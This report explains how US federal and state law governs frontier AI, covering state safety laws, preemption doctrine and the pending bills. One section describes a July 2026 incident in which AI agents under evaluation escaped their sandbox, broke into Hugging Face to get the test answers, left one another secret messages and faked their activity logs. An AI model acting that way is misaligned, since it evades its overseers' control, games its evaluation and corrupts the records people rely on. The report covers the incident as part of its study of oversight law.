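# Federal and State Authority over Frontier AI in the United States, and the Risk of Regulatory Capture

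## Who can make rules for frontier AI in the United States

In the United States, both the federal government and the states have authority to regulate artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the most capable AI models, but Congress has not passed one. Members of both parties have drafted bills, and the best known would override much of the three states' laws. The companies that build the models have also voluntarily made a series of safety promises.

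### What the rules cover

Legislators have identified the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. The main state laws and federal bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. Ten thousand data-center chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second continuously, would need about four months to reach that number.

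A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to train one. "Large" frontier developers have heavier duties, and each law or bill sets its own threshold for "large". A June 2026 House draft set it at $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The bill that grew out of that draft, the FRONTIER Act, ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said it would reach only a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

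Legislators are worried about what a model can do, and they use the computing threshold as a proxy for that. A developer who finds a way to train with less computing can reach the same ability while staying under the threshold. The drafters seem to have expected this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the House draft with the state laws, notes that both California's law and the draft provide for later recommendations on updating the definitions.

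Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Most of the rules try to reduce it through the same four duties. A developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must notify the government within a fixed time of critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. It must let outside auditors check its safety measures. It may not retaliate against employees who report violations or dangers. The audit is the newest duty. Illinois requires one, and the House draft would also have the government license the auditors.

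All four duties require a developer to disclose information or submit to checks, but none requires it to get a government permit before releasing a model.

### How the Constitution divides the power

A state needs no federal permission to pass a law on frontier AI. Each state has the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people. Congress has no such general authority and may act only under the powers the Constitution lists. The important one here is the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states.

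Courts have read the commerce power broadly, and it almost certainly covers a service that companies sell over the internet to customers in every state. The drafters of federal AI bills still invoke it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that before the House passed a ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, its members had reworded the text to cover AI systems "entered into interstate commerce".

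State and federal power over AI therefore overlap. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to follow it, even when state law conflicts with it. The federal law must be valid, meaning that it rests on one of the powers the Constitution lists and respects the rest of the Constitution. When federal law displaces state law in this way, it is called preemption.

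### Express, conflict and field preemption

Congress can displace state law explicitly in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The federal pesticide statute, for example, forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Such a provision often comes with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force. The pesticide statute lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, as long as they don't permit anything that federal law prohibits.

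A statute can also displace state law without such a provision if a court infers from its structure and purpose that Congress meant it to. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides this implied preemption into two kinds.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with a federal one. The clearest case is when nobody could obey both laws. The Supreme Court's own example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is much harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda had been negligent under state law in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal rules then let carmakers choose among several restraint systems,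 partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags. The Court barred the suit because a state-law duty to install airbags would have removed the choice the federal rules were meant to give. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar suit over a type of seatbelt. Federal rules had also given carmakers a choice in that case, but the Court decided that preserving it was not a significant aim of the regulation.

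Field preemption, the most far-reaching kind, applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. The registration of foreign nationals is one such field. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, even though Arizona had only added its own penalty to an existing federal duty. Because field preemption can invalidate even state laws that agree with federal law, the Court has warned against inferring it too quickly, and it does not treat a long and detailed federal scheme as sufficient evidence by itself.

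Three further points from the primer bear on any future AI statute. First, courts can find implied preemption even when a statute has an express preemption provision. The Court did so in *Geier*, although the car safety statute's express provision did not reach the suit and a savings clause preserved liability under state common law. Second, in some contexts a generally applicable law, such as the law of fraud or negligence, has a better chance of surviving in a field that federal law occupies than a law aimed at the industry. In 2015 the Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines on roughly that ground. Third, courts are supposed to presume that federal law leaves the states' traditional police powers in place unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The weight of this presumption is uncertain. The Supreme Court has applied it in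 some cases and ignored it in others, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies where Congress has written an express preemption provision.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption also varies in how much it lets states add to federal requirements. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal hazardous waste statute, for example, lets states impose "more stringent" requirements. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more. The pesticide labeling rule is an express ceiling, and in *Geier* the Court read the airbag rules as an implied one.

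Much of the argument over frontier AI is about whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling. Under a ceiling, a developer follows one set of rules nationwide. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it as "a single, clear national standard". The drawback is that if the federal standard proves weak, or goes out of date while Congress is busy with other things, no state can fill the gap with its own rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June House draft for this reason, telling Roll Call that it would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

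Congress could also bar state rules without making any of its own. The ban that the House passed in May 2025, for example, would have stopped most state regulation of AI for ten years without setting a federal safety standard for frontier models.

### Why an executive order is not enough

President Donald Trump wants one federal standard to replace state AI rules, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order to advance that goal. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, laws made under it and treaties precedence over state law, but it does not give precedence to a president's statement of policy. An order can have legal force against a state when it draws on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Federal agencies can also preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority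 a statute grants them. Congress has passed no statute authorizing the president or an agency to set rules for frontier models in place of the states.

The December order therefore worked indirectly. It set up a task force to challenge state laws in court on grounds including interference with interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal law (ML Strategies, 2026). It also told White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. A lawsuit directly led Colorado to stop enforcing its broader AI law in April 2026. The developer xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a court then blocked enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's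 Hands*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies".

### Voluntary commitments and regulatory capture

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a developer that no statute requires, such as letting the government test a model before its release. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry consistently steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Both matter to the division of power between federal and state governments, because developers can offer voluntary commitments as a reason not to pass laws, and moving authority from many state governments to one federal office changes whom the industry has to persuade.

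### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed the bill with the moratorium in it by 215 votes to 214. More than 260 state legislators had objected to the measure, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- September 29, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs California's SB 53, the first of the state frontier laws.
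- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws. House Republican leaders had tried the month before to attach a new moratorium to the annual defense bill.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes a four-page framework that urges Congress to preempt state AI laws broadly and to create no new regulator, as reported in Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026).
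- Late spring 2026: The Illinois legislature passes SB 315, the third state frontier law.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs an order that sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share certain frontier models with the government before release, for security testing.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.
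- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill built from the draft's provisions on frontier models. The House refers it to committee.
- September 2026: The White House and frontier developers announce a joint voluntary commitment.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, with control to pass to them in January 2027. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects a "sea change" in congressional oversight. The law firm behind WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to think carefully before they make further voluntary commitments.
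- By early December 2026: Members of the House have put forward revised versions of their proposals on frontier AI.

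## What the state frontier laws require

The three state frontier laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois borrowed it from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York first passed a different law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In March 2026 it replaced that text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which brought the act closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

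### Which companies the laws cover

All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning toward it, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's act reaches only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, a weak limit for a service sold online. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

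Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that doesn't report an incident faces no fine under any of the three laws.

### What a large developer must do

A large developer must publish a safety framework that addresses ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its protections against the theft of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must follow the framework, which makes its promises enforceable. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

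The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The system card that many developers already publish with a model can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them. The laws therefore require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries are due every three months by default.

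| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
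| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
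| Registration and fee | No | Yes; renewed every two years | Yes; renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Power to write detailed rules | Only to recognize federal reporting standards | Broad | None stated |

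The audit is Illinois's main addition. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the transparency duties and followed its framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, which carries its own risks, but may not tie the payment to the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

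New York and Illinois also require registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file that names its main owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the responsible office's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. Registration is the closest any of the laws comes to requiring a permit, but neither state's law gives the office grounds to reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

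### If someone steals a model's weights

If a large developer discovered in March 2027, with all three laws in force, that someone had copied the weights of its best model, it would not have to report this to any of the three states, even though incident reporting seems meant for exactly this kind of event.

All three laws treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. As the laws are worded, a developer that knew the thieves were preparing an attack could wait until someone was hurt before reporting the theft.

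Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, a patient is injured as a result, and the developer learns of it on March 1. The developer must report the incident to New York's new office and to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General by March 4, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16. If more patients are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

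If the developer tells nobody, it could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total, for a first violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for a bigger one. A repeat violation could cost up to $7 million across the three states. The June House draft counts each further day of silence as a new violation, but none of the state laws specifies this. If the developer's framework promised to tell the government about any theft, failing to do so would be a separate violation in California and New York, and in Illinois from 2028.

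Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the incidents that developers must report and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Three of the four categories of incident in the final law require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that developers should have to report theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, because the government needs the information before harm happens. The House draft would go some way toward this. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm.

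### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

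No injuries were reported, so the breach could count as an incident only under the one category that does not require harm. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might satisfy the first two conditions but doubted the third, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

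California's government agreed that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either.

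Later evidence makes the August conclusion less certain. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, though it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The investigation also had limits that a state inquiry might not have accepted. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted it to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

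### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no state had publicly announced a penalty under a frontier law. Only California's law was in force. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range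 autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

After the Hugging Face breach, state officials turned to other laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI. His 2025 agreement with the company, signed when it restructured, included security commitments. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, he also said he was watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

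Fifteen other attorneys general, from states without a frontier law, wrote to OpenAI in August. They suggested that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told it to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could run them safely. So far, then, generally applicable law has given states more grounds for acting against a frontier developer than the frontier laws have.

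Private plaintiffs can do less to enforce these laws. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, and the New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right to sue. SB 53 doesn't say this, and it leaves remedies under other laws intact. A plaintiff could therefore try to invoke it through California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful business practices but requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. SB 53 does let safety employees sue directly if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, and they can seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

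### Thin frameworks and small offices

A developer can publish everything SB 53 requires, and the public may still learn little. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no standard for how well the developer must handle them. xAI meets these requirements with a framework that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls "barebones". It describes the company's safety measures in cursory and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide.

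The penalties may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so a specific promise creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. The complaint against OpenAI depended on a fairly precise commitment about safeguards, and a critic of xAI would have much less to cite. The rule on internal use is similarly weak because a developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but the laws set no minimum for how thorough the assessment must be.

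New York is best equipped to fix this. Its act requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" in a framework, and the new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could. He thinks Illinois has the larger problem, because its audit requirement rests on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards" and the act gives no agency explicit power to define them.

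These laws depend on state staff who understand the technology, and the states have few of them. Fees on large developers in New York and Illinois will help pay for staff, but expertise will take time to build. California has started hiring. Bonta said in February that he was building an AI accountability program in his office, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

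States could rely on federal specialists, but only New York's act expressly lets its office share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California and Illinois let their officials share incident reports, which may contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies.

### Accepting a federal standard instead

Each of the three laws lets a developer satisfy some state duties by meeting a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it does, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules, even if it reports only to the federal government. If it fails to meet the federal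 standard, it violates California law and the Attorney General can sue.

New York's clause works the same way, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report. In both states, the substitution covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish a framework and transparency reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its entire act. That standard must also address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's own, which no federal law yet does.

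These clauses offer a way to avoid duplicate reporting without preemption, but they work only if the standards match. The House draft has a 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, so New York and Illinois would have reason to reject it as weaker than their 72-hour deadlines.

### How much of a patchwork it is

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the text that takes effect in January 2027 contains no audit requirement and no private right to sue. In a February 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican representatives Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York had cited the act as an example of "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state regulations and objected to its annual audits and broad liability.

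Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the state laws are a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the "same core regulatory template".

For the frontier laws, the text supports the second description. In a strict conflict, like the Supreme Court's avocado example, obeying one law means breaking another. Nothing in the three laws forces a developer to do that. A developer can write one framework, in the detail New York requires, and publish it for all three states. It can report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's deadline, and commission one annual audit for Illinois. California and Illinois have also reduced the number of possible rulemakers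 by barring their own cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

The laws still duplicate work for developers, who must deal with three sets of officials, two registrations on different schedules and two fees. One failure to report can bring three penalties. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the paperwork looks modest next to the cost of building a frontier model. Uncertainty could cost more, since three attorneys general may interpret a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently.

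The claim is stronger for state AI law as a whole. Evans and Langworthy counted 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, and their other examples, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and a New York City rule on hiring software, have little in common with SB 53. The frontier laws could also become less alike. New York's office can add requirements by rule, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that the three states now share. But in early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois were still the only states with a frontier law. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for independent verifiers of AI models that year, but the bill they enacted, SB 384, only orders a study.

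## How an act of Congress would displace state AI law

A federal statute would displace the state AI laws described in its preemption clause, so its reach depends largely on a few trigger words in that clause. A savings clause lists exceptions, and a sunset clause may end the preemption on a set date. The rest of the statute determines whether a federal duty replaces the displaced state one. Proposals since 2025 differ on all of these points.

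### How courts read the trigger words

"Relating to" is among the broadest phrases Congress can use to displace state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In the late 1980s, state attorneys general tried to use ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court stopped them. It held that a law relates to fares if it has a connection with them or refers to them, even if it doesn't single out airlines. A state law that affects fares survives only if its effect is very remote.

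A federal statute that displaced every state law "relating to" AI could reach far beyond SB 53. Without a strong savings clause, it might also block the consumer-protection laws that fifteen attorneys general cited to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

The phrase "expressly regulates" is much narrower. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except for their rules against deceptive messages, and it does not displace general state laws such as those on trespass and fraud. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls this a facial test and explains that a state law is displaced only if its own wording names and regulates the forbidden subject.

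*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) makes it difficult for a state to save a law from preemption by rewriting it to regulate a related activity. Federal law bars states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had forbidden slaughterhouses to process pigs that could not walk and had also banned them from selling the meat. The state defended the sales ban as a rule about selling, not slaughtering. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". It reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a ban on selling meat.

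The same reasoning could apply to AI. If Congress barred states from regulating how developers train models, and a state then banned the sale of any model trained without certain safeguards, federal law would probably preempt the sales ban too.

### The 2025 moratorium and the White House framework

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 was worded very broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category can include ordinary software, such as a program that scores job applicants. The moratorium would have exempted generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to use. It would not have replaced state duties with federal ones. Negotiators cut its term from ten years to five before the Senate removed it.

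The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. They could still enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including those that cover AI-generated sexual abuse material.

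The rule about other people's unlawful conduct could matter a great deal for frontier models, because one of the main dangers the state frontier laws address is that someone will use a model to build a weapon. If a state could not penalize the developer in such a case, it might lose part of its general liability law as well as its AI statute.

The framework consists of recommendations, so Congress would still have to choose the words that trigger preemption and decide whether to include a sunset. Because the framework recommends against creating a new regulator, existing agencies would be responsible for any replacement for the state rules.

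### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft paired preemption with substantial federal duties. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the savings clause protects generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as product liability suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

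In place of the state frontier laws, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. They would hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by CAISI, to check their safety measures. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue developers for violations.

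DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with the preemption. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their authority just as the federal rules lapsed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the sunset on preemption as a way to keep Congress engaged with the issue.

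How much state law the draft would displace is disputed, partly because no existing preemption statute uses its phrase "specifically regulating". Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and would also displace California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires larger AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* similarly describes the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment and consumer applications.

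Bullock expects courts to go further. He reads "specifically regulating" as narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", and thinks judges would ask what a state law does in practice. A law would probably be preempted if a developer could realistically comply only by changing how it builds a model. The laws he considers almost certain to be preempted include Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic discrimination, California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Texas could still use its general criminal law against such material, but it would lose the provision aimed at people who build the tools.

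Bullock's reading is plausible but far from certain. He acknowledges that the cases he relies on involved broader wording, and a court could decide that "specifically" limits the clause to laws openly about model development.

The definition of development also creates a problem for the sponsors because it covers only what happens before a model's release, while SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents that happen afterward. California could argue that this requirement regulates "post-deployment activities", which the draft leaves to the states.

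### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, replaced this broad clause with a list of subjects. According to Capitol Releases, its sponsors narrowed the preemption in response to comments they collected on the draft over seven weeks. In a statement that Capitol Releases also carried, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, cited the "narrower preemption" as a reason for confidence.

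In the bill text on Trahan's website, section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk;
- undergoing outside audits or verification of that work;
- reporting safety incidents to a government body.

The savings clause protects generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, rules for companies and people who deploy or use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Section 9 has no expiration date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

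Some of the replacement duties are stricter than the state ones. A developer would have to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, even if nobody had been hurt. None of the three state laws requires this. Each day of a continuing violation could cost the developer another $1 million. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could make it harder for a company to comply with a vague one.

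The duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would have to publish a framework and commission an annual audit of whether it followed that framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an IVO. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

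States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties, although a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violation. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. Their survival matters more because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own.

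The bill also displaces some state law outside section 9. If a model caused a catastrophe, the IVO that had assessed it would be immune from state lawsuits over the harm. Victims could sue the IVO only under a new federal claim for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

#### Gaps and ambiguities in section 9

The bill doesn't define "new", but the word probably means duties beyond those in federal law. If it meant only duties that states create after the act passes, SB 53 would stay in force, which the sponsors plainly don't intend. Under the first reading, a state might be able to keep a rule identical to a federal one and enforce it with its own penalties.

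The provision on incident reporting may also be too broad. The first two areas in section 9 are limited to catastrophic risk, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". That wording could cover a state rule requiring developers of medical AI to report errors that injured patients, even though the FRONTIER Act would require no such report from a developer without a frontier model. A court might avoid this result by relying on the provision's heading, which refers to "Frontier AI". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation raises a similar concern about state laws that protect patients and consumers.

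Carson also objects to the timing. Section 9 has no delayed start, so states would have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as the bill became law. But developers would have at least a year to publish federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. In the meantime, developers might have to report only incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The wait for IVOs could be much longer, because the one-year deadline for very large developers to retain one would not start until the department had licensed an IVO with room for clients.

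States could do little to get around section 9. Suppose a state let hospitals use only models whose developers published a safety framework. The rule would formally regulate hospitals, but under *National Meat* a court would probably treat it as regulating developers. The savings clause wouldn't save the rule, because it protects rules for deployers only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers. But the state could set the same condition for its own purchases, because the clause also protects state procurement. A state with California's budget could influence developers considerably through its purchases.

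### Three state laws under four proposals

The table compares how four proposals would likely affect SB 53's incident reporting rules, AB 2013 and a child-safety chatbot law such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act.

| | SB 53: incident reports | AB 2013: training data summaries | Child-safety chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House text | Falls; no federal replacement | Falls; no federal replacement | Probably falls, because it is specific to AI |
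| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably falls | Probably falls, as regulation of development | Unclear; the framework protects generally applicable child-protection laws |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Falls, according to the sponsors, though the text leaves room for doubt about incidents after release; federal reports due in 15 days | Falls; Bullock and Trahan's office agree | Disputed |
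| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Falls, if its duties count as "new"; federal reports due in 72 hours | Survives, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk | Survives under the exception for minors |

The June draft leaves the chatbot law in doubt because compliance may involve both deployment and development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public to be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to training or testing. Bullock is unsure about the many state laws that claim to regulate only a chatbot's "operator". If a law requires a chatbot to remind children that it isn't human, the operator can comply by adding a notice. But if it requires the chatbot never to encourage self-harm, the company may have to fine-tune the model, which the draft counts as development.

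### The Senate draft

Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, have been negotiating a separate bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the bill's terms in September, using Reuters reporting based on Senate aides and others close to the talks.

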